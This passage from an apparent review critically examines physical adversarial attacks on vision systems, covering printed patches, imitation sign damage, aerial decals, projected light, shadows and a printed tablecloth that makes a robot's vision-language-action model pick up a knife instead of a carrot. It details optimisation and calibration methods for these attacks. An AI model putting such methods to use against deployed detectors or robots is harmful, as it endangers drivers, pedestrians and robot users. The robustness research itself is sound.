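A stop sign is flat and rigid, so a sticker on it keeps its shape and position. Thys and colleagues (2019) instead put a pattern on a board that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection. The board stays flat, but the person can raise, lower or tilt it. A board turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide. The pattern may also cover a different part of the body than the designer expected. The patches that Bagley and colleagues tried on real people mostly failed when the person moved or turned.

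Clothing also folds, and a fold 2 centimetres deep running down a printed T-shirt hides a strip of the pattern about 4 centimetres wide and brings the areas on either side together. Designers simulate cloth with thin-plate splines, which can squeeze that strip but do not normally hide it, because the warp is smooth. The wearer can also cover the pattern, as the volunteers in the thermal coat experiment did by crossing their arms.

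An experimenter can ask a volunteer to stand still, face the camera and smooth out the shirt. This makes trials easier to compare, but it also keeps the shirt almost flat and rigid, so the result is weak evidence of how the shirt would perform on someone walking.

### Printed patches against driving detectors

Researchers have recently tried to make one patch work on several detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a method that optimises a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and tests the patch on a third detector, SSD. During training, the program pastes the patch onto the centre of every object the detectors find, always at the same size relative to the object. It also rotates the images slightly and changes their colours. Sometimes it blanks out a square of the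 patch so that the attack does not depend on one small area.

The digital tests compare AdvAD with grey, white and random-noise patches. On one large set of photographs, the mean average precision of the three detectors was 54.2% with a grey patch, 50.5% with a white one and 28.3% with AdvAD. The pattern lowered the score by about 22 points more than covering part of the object in white. An older patch, AdvPatch, reached 32.1%, so AdvAD improved on it by less than 4 points. The method also adjusts the weight given to each detector during training, but removing this feature raised the scores by at most 0.4 points.

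The paper provides much less physical evidence. In one test, the researchers printed complete images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints, much as Kurakin and colleagues did. In another, they put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors, and recorded the scenes from several viewpoints. They report high success rates, but the main text does not include the rates, the number of trials or the distances. It includes only example pictures of detections with and without the patch.

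The physical comparison also has no blank patch of the same size, so in any of the pictures, the detector might have missed the object because a sheet of paper covered part of it. The white-patch result suggests that the pattern has a real effect in software, but nobody has measured how much of this effect remains after printing.

### Imitation damage on road signs

People may notice a bright patch on a road sign but usually overlook faded paint. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) disguised the perturbation as cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint. They trained a generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. Given a picture of a clean sign and a list of numbers called a style code, the generator draws the sign with the damage the code describes.

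The attack searches for a style code that makes the classifier fail. It tries 30 random variations of the code at each of up to 15 increasing strengths and continues from the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its original answer. It stops at the first wrong label. The attacker needs only the classifier's confidence scores, and the search takes at most about 450 queries.

In digital tests, the attack fooled eight classifiers in an average of 91.4% of cases on one set of signs and 93.3% on another. On a scale of 1 to 5, 32 people rated the realism of the attack images at 3.66, compared with 4.17 for photographs of real signs and 2.17 for signs altered with a simulated laser beam.

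Irshad and colleagues present this as a threat that can emerge passively as signs age, but their results suggest that ordinary ageing is much less harmful than optimised damage. An ordinary classifier correctly read 90.1% of real signs with natural damage. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the large gap suggests that most of the attack's success comes from optimising the damage.

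The researchers printed clean and altered versions of a 50 speed-limit sign and photographed them with an iPhone 11, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. In the published examples, the classifier misreads the altered sign. The paper does not list the distances or give a success rate.

A print also differs from real damage because it is only ink on a flat surface, whereas rust has its own texture and reflects light differently from paint. The test therefore supports an attack in which someone replaces or covers a sign with a print, but not one in which someone makes a metal sign corrode in the required pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not model changes in shape or in how damaged material reflects light.

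### A tablecloth that redirects a robot

A robot on a fixed table gives an attacker more stable conditions than a road does. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Some of these models produce an intermediate plan before they move. GraspVLA, the model used in the physical tests, first predicts a box around the object it will pick up, then a grasp position, and then the movement.

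The attacker wants the robot to pick up a knife when it is told to "pick up carrot". With white-box access to the model, the program optimises a printed patch so that the predicted box and movement both match those for the knife. Because the cameras stay fixed at the front and side of the table, the program can use a homography, a 3-by-3 matrix that maps each point on the flat patch to a pixel in the camera image. It also applies expectation over transformation to allow for smaller changes.

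Colour calibration accounts for the combined effect of the printer, the lamp and the camera. The researchers print a board of reference colours and photograph it in real conditions. They then pair each colour's value in the file with its value in the photograph and fit a small neural network to these pairs. The network has three inputs for red, green and blue, two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs, for a total of 387 parameters.

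During optimisation, every colour in the patch passes through this network before the program places the patch in the camera image. If a bright red in the file, (255, 0, 0), comes out as a dull (180, 50, 45) in the photograph, the robot model receives the dull red in the simulation too, so the patch cannot depend on a contrast that the printer will lose. Gradients pass back through the network to the original colours. Unlike the non-printability score, which only discourages colours that print badly, this method predicts what each colour will look like.

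The network treats every pixel separately, so it cannot represent blur or a shadow across part of the table. Its predictions may also become inaccurate if someone changes the lamp or the camera adjusts its white balance.

The effect of calibration on the attack's success is unknown. Huang and colleagues state that patches designed only in software generally fail after printing, and their pictures show that calibrated colours look closer to the real photograph. But they do not compare success rates with and without calibration. That comparison would require only another print and another series of trials.

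They did measure how often the complete attack worked:

| Printed patch | Trials | Robot completed the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 cm, uncovered | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| 57 × 43 cm tablecloth, pixels optimised directly | 50 | 19 (38%) |
| 57 × 43 cm tablecloth, smoother pattern | 50 | 17 (34%) |

These rates are too uncertain to rank the designs. With 5 successes in 15 trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The attack on the same robot model succeeded in 75.8% of simulated runs, but those runs used other objects and scenes, so printing is not the only possible reason for the drop.

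With the small patch, the attack changed the robot's plan for at least one step in 13 of the 15 trials, but it usually failed to keep control until the end. The arm's movement changes the camera image, and large movements produce views unlike those used in the optimisation. In several failures, the model also drew its box around the patch instead of the knife.

The real tablecloth worked in more than a third of trials with objects standing on it. This is surprising because, in simulation, covering 10% of the patch's area at the centre reduced success against GraspVLA to zero, and covering 10% at the edge reduced it to 8.6%. The tablecloth had about six times the area of the small patch, which may have helped, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

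The physical trials did not include a control with a harmless tablecloth. This omission matters less here than for AdvAD, because an ordinary tablecloth pattern is unlikely to make a robot choose a knife when asked for a carrot. In simulation, random-noise patches produced the attacker's chosen action in only 0.3% of runs.

### What the experimenters held fixed

The studies differ in which conditions they varied and which they kept the same.

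| Study | Kept the same | Allowed to vary | What the rates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Indoor setting; straight-on view; software restores picture size | Small changes in distance, angle and light | 102 images per condition |
| Lu and colleagues, A4 prints | Camera; two set distances | Sign image and attack method | 100 prints per version for the detector attacks |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Classifier receives a cropped sign | Distance and angle; road conditions in the driving test | Stationary images and video frames |
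| AdvAD | Not specified | Viewpoint, light and background | No physical rate |
| Irshad and colleagues | One type of sign; one phone | Distance, angle, indoor and outdoor light | No physical rate |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot, camera positions and instruction | Arm position during each trial | 15 or 50 attempts per patch |

A success under controlled conditions shows that at least one adversarial pattern can still fool a particular model after passing through a particular printer, light and camera. The imaging chain therefore does not always destroy such patterns. However, the success rate applies only to the conditions the experimenter chose. Wei, Wang and colleagues found that changing the camera alone can alter the rate drastically.

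None of these experiments tested whether weeks of rain, dirt and sunlight would weaken a print. The road-sign tests measure only the output of a classifier or detector, so they do not show whether a car would brake. The robot experiment also counts completed actions, and its success rates are much lower than the share of trials in which the attack changed at least one step of the plan.

A large number of photographs can also make a result look more general than it is. A hundred photographs of one sticker show how well that sticker works from different positions, but not how often a newly designed sticker would work. Kurakin and colleagues tested many images from almost one view, Lu and colleagues tested many prints from two distances, and Eykholt and colleagues tested a few designs from many views. In a stronger experiment, researchers would print 20 separately designed patterns and photograph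 each from the same 20 positions, with a harmless print of the same size beside it. The 400 pairs of photographs would show how much of the variation comes from the pattern and how much from the view.

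## Null results, control conditions and aerial tests

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a square decal for the top of a vehicle, meant to hide the vehicle from software that analyses pictures taken from above. They tested every adversarial pattern alongside a harmless one of the same size, a comparison that most of the laboratory studies lack. Most of their tests were simulated, but they also printed the decal and photographed it on model vehicles. The printed decal never worked at the altitudes they had simulated, though the test was too small to show that it can't work there.

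### Three limits on a printed decal

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the results to find out which colours their printer could reproduce. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They reduced the printed colours to a palette of eight and made the optimiser choose from these and the colours of an ordinary cargo marking that the decal had to resemble. Unlike a non-printability score, this rules out unprintable colours altogether.

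The decal also has to fit on one flat panel. Software can paste a pattern across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could attach such a decal to a real truck. The main tests used a decal 2.0 metres square.

The third limit is the detail that a camera loses at altitude. The decal's design file is 256 texels wide, and each image pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground, so the number of texels across one pixel is

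256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17

The decal therefore fills about 36 by 36 pixels, and each pixel averages about 51 texels, so detail the size of a single texel (8 millimetres) disappears. The camera needs at least one pixel for each stripe, so it cannot record stripes narrower than 5.6 centimetres. Blocks of colour 10 or 20 centimetres wide remain visible, with blurred edges. The design file contains 196,608 colour values, but the picture of the decal contains only about 3,800. During optimisation, the program blurs the pattern to match the camera's resolution, so the attack cannot depend on detail that the camera will lose.

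In the simulation, a pixel covers 0.056 metres when the camera is about 40 metres up. Doubling the altitude doubles the number of texels per pixel. Against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that labels every pixel of an image, the decal succeeded in 69.1% of near-overhead pictures from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres.

The constraints make the attack less successful even before anyone prints the decal. With a smaller decal, 1.2 metres across, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% without constraints to 0.1% with all of them. One constraint was that the decal had to resemble a cargo marking, so the physical limits may not explain the whole drop.

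The attack is also much weaker when one decal has to work for every picture. In a test on 24 simulated pictures, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each picture. These decals succeeded every time and made the model miss 26.2% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. The general-purpose decal succeeded in 41.7% of the same pictures and made the model miss only 3.0% of the pixels outside its area. A real decal has to work as the camera moves, so the rates for separately optimised decals are an upper limit that no attacker could expect to reach.

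### Printable colours against thirteen targets

To measure the effect of the printer's colours, Shrestha and colleagues compared two decals that shared all 17 recorded optimisation settings and differed only in their palettes. One used evenly spaced colours, including some the printer could not produce, and the other used the printer's measured colours. The researchers optimised each decal three times from different random seeds.

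They tested the decals on eleven models. One of these, CLIPSeg, detects whatever a text prompt describes, and they ran it with three prompts, making thirteen conditions. The test set had 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles that the optimiser had not used. A view counts as a trial only if the model detects the vehicle without a decal, and the attack succeeds if the model then fails to detect it with one. The table gives average success rates over the three runs and the rate for the plain cargo marking.

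| Model | Task | Plain marking | Evenly spaced colours | Measured colours | Do the two sets of runs overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | No |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Segmentation | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Segmentation | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | Yes |
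| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Segmentation from text | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Segmentation from text | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | No |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | Almost |
| FCOS | Detection | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | No |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | No |

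The thirteenth condition has no success rate because CLIPSeg, prompted with "a vehicle seen from above", found no vehicles even without a decal. DeepLabv3's high rates should also be interpreted cautiously, because it found the vehicle in only 27% of the views before a decal was added.

Restricting the decal to measured, printable colours made it clearly stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models but clearly weaker against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. In the first pair of runs, the restricted decal had done better against all six ordinary segmentation models, so reporting only those runs would have made the result look much more consistent.

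Surprisingly, a smaller choice of colours could help an attacker. An obvious explanation is that duller or fewer colours push the optimiser towards coarse shapes that the camera can still record. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0.

The first test varied the saturation of an eight-colour palette. The measured palette succeeded in 15.1% of cases. More saturated versions, including one slightly more saturated than the evenly spaced palette, succeeded in 14.6% and 14.2%, differences well within the variation between runs. Halving the saturation lowered the rate to 10.3%. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. Three palettes with random hues but the same number of colours, lightness and approximate saturation succeeded in 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of cases.

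The choice of hues therefore matters more than the number of colours or their vividness, at least for this model. Nobody knows why the printer's colours suit this model. Each palette had only one run, so differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

### Harmless objects of the same size

A size-matched control is a harmless design of the same size as the attack decal, put in the same place. It measures how often a decal succeeds just by covering part of the vehicle. Subtracting the control's success rate from the attack's gives the contribution of the optimised pattern.

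The adversarial pattern added very little for the detectors. The decal with measured colours fooled FCOS in 5.6% of cases, and the plain cargo marking in 4.9%. For Faster R-CNN, the plain marking reached about 40% of the decal's rate. CLIPSeg missed about a third of the vehicles with the plain marking, so its high miss rates with the decal overstate the adversarial pattern's effect several times over.

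A control can also reveal an effect that is not apparent from the raw results. On a simulated box truck, SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the plain white roof. The control, a cargo marking, increased the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by 0.153 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the adversarial decal increased it by 0.128. The comparison suggests that the decal's optimised pattern slightly reduced the benefit of having a marking there. Without the control, the decal would appear only to help the model.

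The decal's measured advantage also depends on the control. In the first run, the decal with measured colours fooled SegFormer-B0 in 12.7% of cases, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%, and the cargo marking in 0.1%. The decal's advantage is therefore nearly 13 points over the marking but only 4.5 over the square. Shrestha and colleagues use the cargo marking for their net rates, and using the grey square for every model could change some of their conclusions.

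Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar problem with patches on car roofs. In their digital tests, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random pattern and 6.0% with an optimised one. The random pattern alone caused 72% of the total drop, but Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their confidence measurements give this more support, since the random pattern reduced the detector's confidence by 29.1% and the optimised pattern reduced it by 72.6%.

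### No successes in 21 pairs

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance looks the same size as a real vehicle seen from the air. They took 24 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed a vehicle with and without the decal, photographed from the same position seconds apart. In 21 pairs, the equivalent altitude was within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. In those pairs, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and all 21 with it.

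Zero successes in 21 trials does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)²¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

If the true success rate were above 13.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would have been below 5%. Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated rate of 12.1% for near-overhead views. If the printed decal had worked at that rate, the chance of seeing no successes would have been 6.7%, just above the 5% cut-off. The result therefore does not exclude the simulated rate, but it is also consistent with a decal that never works. Three more independent pairs without a success would have lowered the bound to 11.7%, below the simulated rate.

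The bound is also less reliable than it looks because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. If they always did, the experiment would amount to seven trials and the upper bound would be 35%.

The 12.1% may not be the right comparison. Shrestha and colleagues do not state which model it refers to, and no detector exceeded 11% at any simulated viewing angle. Over the whole simulated test set, the decal fooled RetinaNet in about 5.1% of cases. At that rate, it would be expected to produce about one success in 21 trials even if printing did not weaken it. The plain marking, at 3.4%, would have produced 0.7 successes on average. The physical experiment therefore had almost no chance of distinguishing a decal that survived printing from one that did not.

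A physical test on segmentation models would have been more informative, because the decal worked better against them in simulation. But the segmentation model outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal, so the researchers could not run this test.

They also report one success among the three pairs outside the simulated range, all taken at close distance. Including those pairs gives one success in 23 usable trials and an upper bound of about 19%. They suggest collecting around 100 usable pairs. If 100 independent pairs produced no successes, the bound would be about 3%.

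### When the attack itself is badly designed

An attack can fail because its designer made a mistake, which may make the model look more robust than it is. Shrestha and colleagues nearly overestimated the robustness of UPerNet-Swin-T in this way. A decal designed with full access to the model succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the plain marking. They then found that the optimiser had been making the decal worse over time. After they changed the loss function and the way the program chose colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

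Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, report a more complete failure. Their printed patches were meant to make a detector report many false objects and miss real ones nearby. They put the patches on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground along its route at a desert property in California. A drone followed the Jeep and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres).

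The attacks had worked well on digital images. A detector trained on overhead pictures of cars had a mean average precision of 0.45 without a patch, 0.27 with a large random patch and zero with an optimised patch of the same size. In the desert footage, however, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

The researchers checked for simple mistakes with positive controls, conditions where the effect should appear if the equipment works. A patch pasted digitally into a desert frame did fool the detector. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches also produced false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none, so printing alone had not destroyed the patterns.

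A likely cause is that the prints were too small. One patch was 160 pixels wide in training images where each pixel covered 0.3 metres, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The largest prints were about 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. If the drone's lens had the same field of view as the camera in the decal simulation, such a print would have been about 11 pixels wide from 122 metres. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its intended size removed its effect.

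The designers also did little to prepare the patches for such changes. They used expectation over transformation for only one patch and saw no noticeable improvement, but they varied its size only between half and double, far too narrow a range for a 40-fold change. The experiment is good evidence that an attack can work on image files and fail completely outdoors, but weak evidence about patches designed for the right size and altitude.

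Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches are not currently a serious threat to overhead detectors, though they accept that other physical attacks might work. They did not compare patches with ordinary camouflage or decoys, but they argue that this should be done, since an attacker has little reason to use a complicated method that does no better.

### Roof patches seen from a balcony and a drone

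Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, found strong effects on the detection of real cars. They placed a printed patch of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on a car's roof, or laid three printed strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars from above.

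Du and colleagues divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch reduced average confidence by three quarters. In the side street, roof patches produced ratios from 0.197 to 0.343, including on moving cars. The ground strips were weaker, at 0.429 and 0.748, although they had been stronger than the roof patches in digital tests. A roof patch moves with the car, but a small parking error changes where the car sits between the strips.

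Only the digital tests included a random pattern, and they give a rough idea of how much of the physical effect came from covering the roof. In the side street, a digital random patch reduced confidence by 29.0%, compared with 66 to 80% for the printed adversarial patches in the physical test, so covering the roof is unlikely to explain the whole effect there. In the car park, a digital random patch reduced confidence by 51.3%. The printed adversarial patches reduced it by 25%, 49% and 79% on three cars, so only the 79% reduction clearly exceeds what a random pattern might have done.

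Du and colleagues gave their patches much better conditions than Hartnett and colleagues did. They optimised the patches on 780 photographs of the same street and 500 of the same car park, taken from the same heights as the test videos, and simulated each patch at roughly its real size. An attacker who knows where the camera will be could do the same, but the results do not show how the patches would perform at another site or altitude.

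A system can still report a car after the detector's confidence score drops. If the score starts at 0.9 and the ratio is 0.748, it falls to 0.67, and a system that accepts scores above 0.5 would still report the car.

Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence that physical attacks are much weaker than digital ones. However, all eleven physical results in Woo and Lee's paper are identical to those of Du and colleagues. The video frame counts also match, and the caption of the results table cites the earlier paper. Woo and Lee therefore add no new physical measurements, and they conclude that the patches do transfer.

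Du and colleagues had found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow during optimisation made the patches less effective. In Woo and Lee's new digital tests, the effect depended on the measure. Patches optimised with weather reduced confidence less than those optimised without it, but they lowered mean average precision more, in all three placements and with or without weather in the test images.

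### One patch from many viewpoints

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) combines real scenes with controlled viewpoints. It builds a 3D model of a real place from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the place as many small, soft blobs of colour. It then attaches a fixed patch to an object in the model and renders the result from new positions.

The output is a map of the conditions in which the attack succeeds, which Yuan and Zhang call the attack's operational envelope. A patch that works only from directly in front at 5 metres has a narrow envelope, even if it always works from that position.

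In a comparison with physical photographs of seven scenes, the method's overall success rates were 99.30% consistent with the real ones, versus 93.54% for pasting the patch flat onto photographs. The flat method sometimes predicted high success from close, steep angles where the physical patch almost never worked. A high overall score, including the 99.30%, can therefore hide a serious error in one group of views.

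Yuan and Zhang tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes. Attacks that succeeded from the view used to design them often failed outside a narrow range of positions. In the driving scenes, the range also depended on the viewing direction and the model under attack. Simulating changes in 3D viewpoint during optimisation widened the range, while penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes mainly affected how the patch looked.

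Success in the decal simulation similarly depended on viewpoint. Against SegFormer-B0, it fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees.

AdvScene covers flat patches in mostly static scenes. It does not model clothing that folds, and Yuan and Zhang do not claim that it simulates every physical condition. AdvScene makes comparisons between viewpoints fairer, as do the matched tests in CARLA by Lian and colleagues, but researchers still need real photographs to check its predictions.

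### Missing tests and unpublished failures

Physical attacks might look more reliable in the literature than they are if researchers publish successes more often than failures. The aerial studies provide only limited evidence on this. Du and colleagues identify two earlier studies whose aerial patches were never printed and tested outdoors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) lists several physically untested attacks on aerial models, and Shrestha and colleagues describe most of the published evidence as digital.

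Nobody reported a physical test in these cases, but that does not mean someone ran one and hid the result. None of these studies estimates how many failures went unpublished. The published failures would also be hard to combine into an overall rate, because Hartnett and colleagues judged some of their results by eye and did not report how many frames they examined.

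## Experiments with projected light, shadows and camera timing

An attacker who changes only the light on an object does not need to print anything and can switch the pattern off, but the attack depends on the brightness of the surroundings, the colour of the object and the distance to the light source. Unlike a laser aimed at a LiDAR, projected light normally reaches the camera only after the object has reflected it.

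### Projected light on a coloured surface

In each colour channel, the light that a matte surface sends to the camera is roughly proportional to

ρ (A + P)

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects in that channel, A is the ambient light and P is the projected light. A projector can add light but cannot take any away, so P is never negative.

Suppose a projector spreads 3,000 lumens over one square metre. The white parts of its pattern then receive 3,000 lux on top of the ambient light, and the black parts ideally receive nothing extra. The table shows how much contrast remains in different surroundings. The last column assumes the camera sets its exposure so that the white parts have a pixel value of 200 out of 255, and applies a typical tone curve (a power of 1/2.2).

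| Surroundings | Ambient light | Brightness of white parts relative to black | Pixel value of black parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 400 lux | 8.5 | 76 |
| Overcast day | 10,000 lux | 1.3 | 178 |
| Direct sun | 100,000 lux | 1.03 | 197 |

In direct sun, the whole pattern spans three brightness levels, which camera noise can easily hide. Moving the projector twice as far back without zooming in also weakens the pattern, because the same light covers four times the area. On an overcast day, this reduces the ratio from 1.3 to 1.075.

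The reflectance ρ cancels out of these ratios, but it still determines how large a change the camera records. The same blue light produces a change 16 times as large on a white wall that reflects 80% of blue as on a red sign that reflects 5%. An attacker can therefore use fewer colours on a strongly coloured object, and hardly any on a black one.

### Optimising with a real projector and camera

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, first measured how much less effective a patch becomes when printed. They designed patches in software for five objects and two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted into the image and 0.90 with the same patch printed. The researchers attribute the weaker effect partly to printed colours, since 99% of pixels differed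 between the digital and printed patches. This count is not very informative, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart.

PAPLA replaces the simulation with the real scene. A projector casts a pattern on the object, a camera photographs the result, and the detector processes the photograph. A program then adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence, and the cycle repeats. Every photograph already contains the effects of the real surface, light and lens, so the attacker doesn't need a renderer or a colour map. The program still has to estimate how a change in the pattern will change the photograph, because it can't compute exact gradients through a physical scene, but a poor estimate shows up in the next photograph.

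The method takes time because every update needs a new photograph. Biton and colleagues report no running times. If an attack needs 1,000 updates and the system waits 0.2 seconds for each photograph, the waiting alone takes more than three minutes, while anyone nearby can see the pattern changing. The attacker also needs a clear line of sight, a still object with a solid surface, a camera that sees roughly what the victim's camera will see, and a copy of the detector or something close to it.

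In the laboratory, the projected patches worked much better than the printed ones. The table shows the YOLOv3 detector's confidence in each object. The camera had two lenses, and the last column shows the higher of the two confidence scores.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
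| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The higher scores in the last column suggest that the patterns are sensitive to viewpoint. A pattern that nearly hides the car from one lens may leave it fairly visible to the lens beside it.

The comparison with printing is not entirely fair, because the projected patches changed the image about four times as much as the printed ones, partly because light spilled beyond the edges of the patch. Some of the advantage may come from the patches being brighter rather than from optimising them in the real scene. Biton and colleagues could have tested this by projecting a harmless pattern of the same brightness, or the patch they had designed in software, but they report neither control.

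The patches also transferred unevenly between models. A projected patch designed using YOLOv3 reduced that detector's confidence in the stop sign to zero but had no effect on three other detectors.

### Projector strength, distance and surface colour

To find out which conditions matter, Biton and colleagues attacked a 33-centimetre model car under every combination of three projectors, three levels of room light, three distances and three angles, making 81 runs in total. The table gives the median fall in YOLOv3's confidence for each condition across all settings of the others.

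| Condition | Settings | Median fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 1,800 / 3,000 / 6,000 lumens | 6.7% / 9.2% / 29.6% |
| Room light | 100 / 200 / 400 lux | 12.7% / 10.6% / 8.9% |
| Camera distance | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 metres | 0.7% / 15.9% / 76.5% |
| Camera angle | −20° / 0° / 20° | 10.5% / 45.5% / 6.3% |

Only the effect of distance was statistically significant. Projector output and room light changed the results in the direction the additive model predicts, but the runs varied too much to confirm either effect.

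Surprisingly, the attack worked better from farther away, probably because the detector was already close to failing. Beyond 1.5 metres it could not find the car even without a patch, so at 1.5 metres a small disturbance may have been enough to make it fail. The result does not show that projected patches generally become more effective with distance.

Biton and colleagues conclude that PAPLA is robust to different lighting, but the three light levels they tested were all indoor. An overcast day is about 25 times as bright as their brightest room.

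Surface colour had a clearer effect. In a separate test, the researchers projected patches onto six ceramic cups that differed only in colour. Averaged over three runs, the confidence of the detector Faster R-CNN fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on the green one, 46% on the orange one and 45% on the blue one.

In outdoor tests, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. These results show that optimisation outside a laboratory is possible, but they cover only one car and one sign. The confidence also fluctuated between updates, so the final value is weak evidence of how long the object would have stayed hidden.

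### One projection for many viewpoints

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, return to simulation to make one pattern work from many camera positions, but they build the simulation from photographs of the real scene. They photograph an object from 18 positions while projecting several known patterns on it. From these images, the program estimates the object's shape and reflectance, the ambient light, and the projector's blur and brightness. It then optimises one faint pattern against three classifiers from all 18 positions at once.

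For the physical test, the researchers projected the finished pattern and photographed five scenes from 20 new positions each. Counting one classifier's answer to one photograph as a trial, and using three strength settings, they ran 900 trials for each type of attack. Attacks aiming for any wrong label succeeded in 74.89% of trials, and attacks aiming for a chosen label succeeded in 32.00%. The earlier method described in *CAPAA* (2025), also meant to work on several classifiers and from changing camera positions, reached 56.89% and 18.78% in the same scenes.

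In three other scenes, patterns optimised from all 18 positions caused a wrong label in 90.93% of trials, compared with 50.74% for patterns optimised from one position.

The success rates for causing any wrong label may be somewhat inflated. Han and colleagues define the correct label as the one that a classifier gives most often across views of the object in plain light. If the classifier would have given a different label from some angle even without the attack, that error still counts as a success. This problem affects the success rates for causing a chosen label much less.

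Preparation took 45 to 60 minutes of computing per scene, in addition to the photography. The method requires the object to stay exactly in place, since even a slight movement shifts the pattern relative to the surface. It worked poorly on dark objects, such as a black and brown basketball, which reflected too little light for the program to reconstruct them accurately.

PAPLA does not need a simulation, but it adapts to one viewpoint. VIPA covers many viewpoints if its reconstruction is accurate. According to Han and colleagues, Nichols and Jasper had worked without a simulation before PAPLA, in 2018, although they searched only for the position and colour of a single projected pixel.

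### Shadows on road signs

Bright sun makes a projector ineffective, but an attacker needs it to cast a strong shadow. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used such shadows to mislead road-sign classifiers. This is a real version of the attack on the pendulum's shadow.

The attack models a shadow as a triangle on the sign. Inside the triangle, the program multiplies the lightness of each pixel by a coefficient k and leaves the colour alone. In a sample of 400 photographs, shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of unshaded ones (k = 0.43), and the colour values barely changed. The attacker chooses only six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners, and needs only the classifier's confidence scores to search for them.

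In digital tests, each trial used one image of a sign with a triangle designed for that image. The researchers attacked one classifier of American signs and one of German signs.

| Shadow coefficient k | Success, American signs | Success, German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark shadow) | 100% | 97.37% |
| 0.43 (average) | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 0.70 (faint shadow) | 72.71% | 66.73% |

At the average darkness, a successful attack took about 91 queries for the American signs and 127 for the German ones. The test excluded signs that were already dark or in shadow, so the rates apply to well-lit signs.

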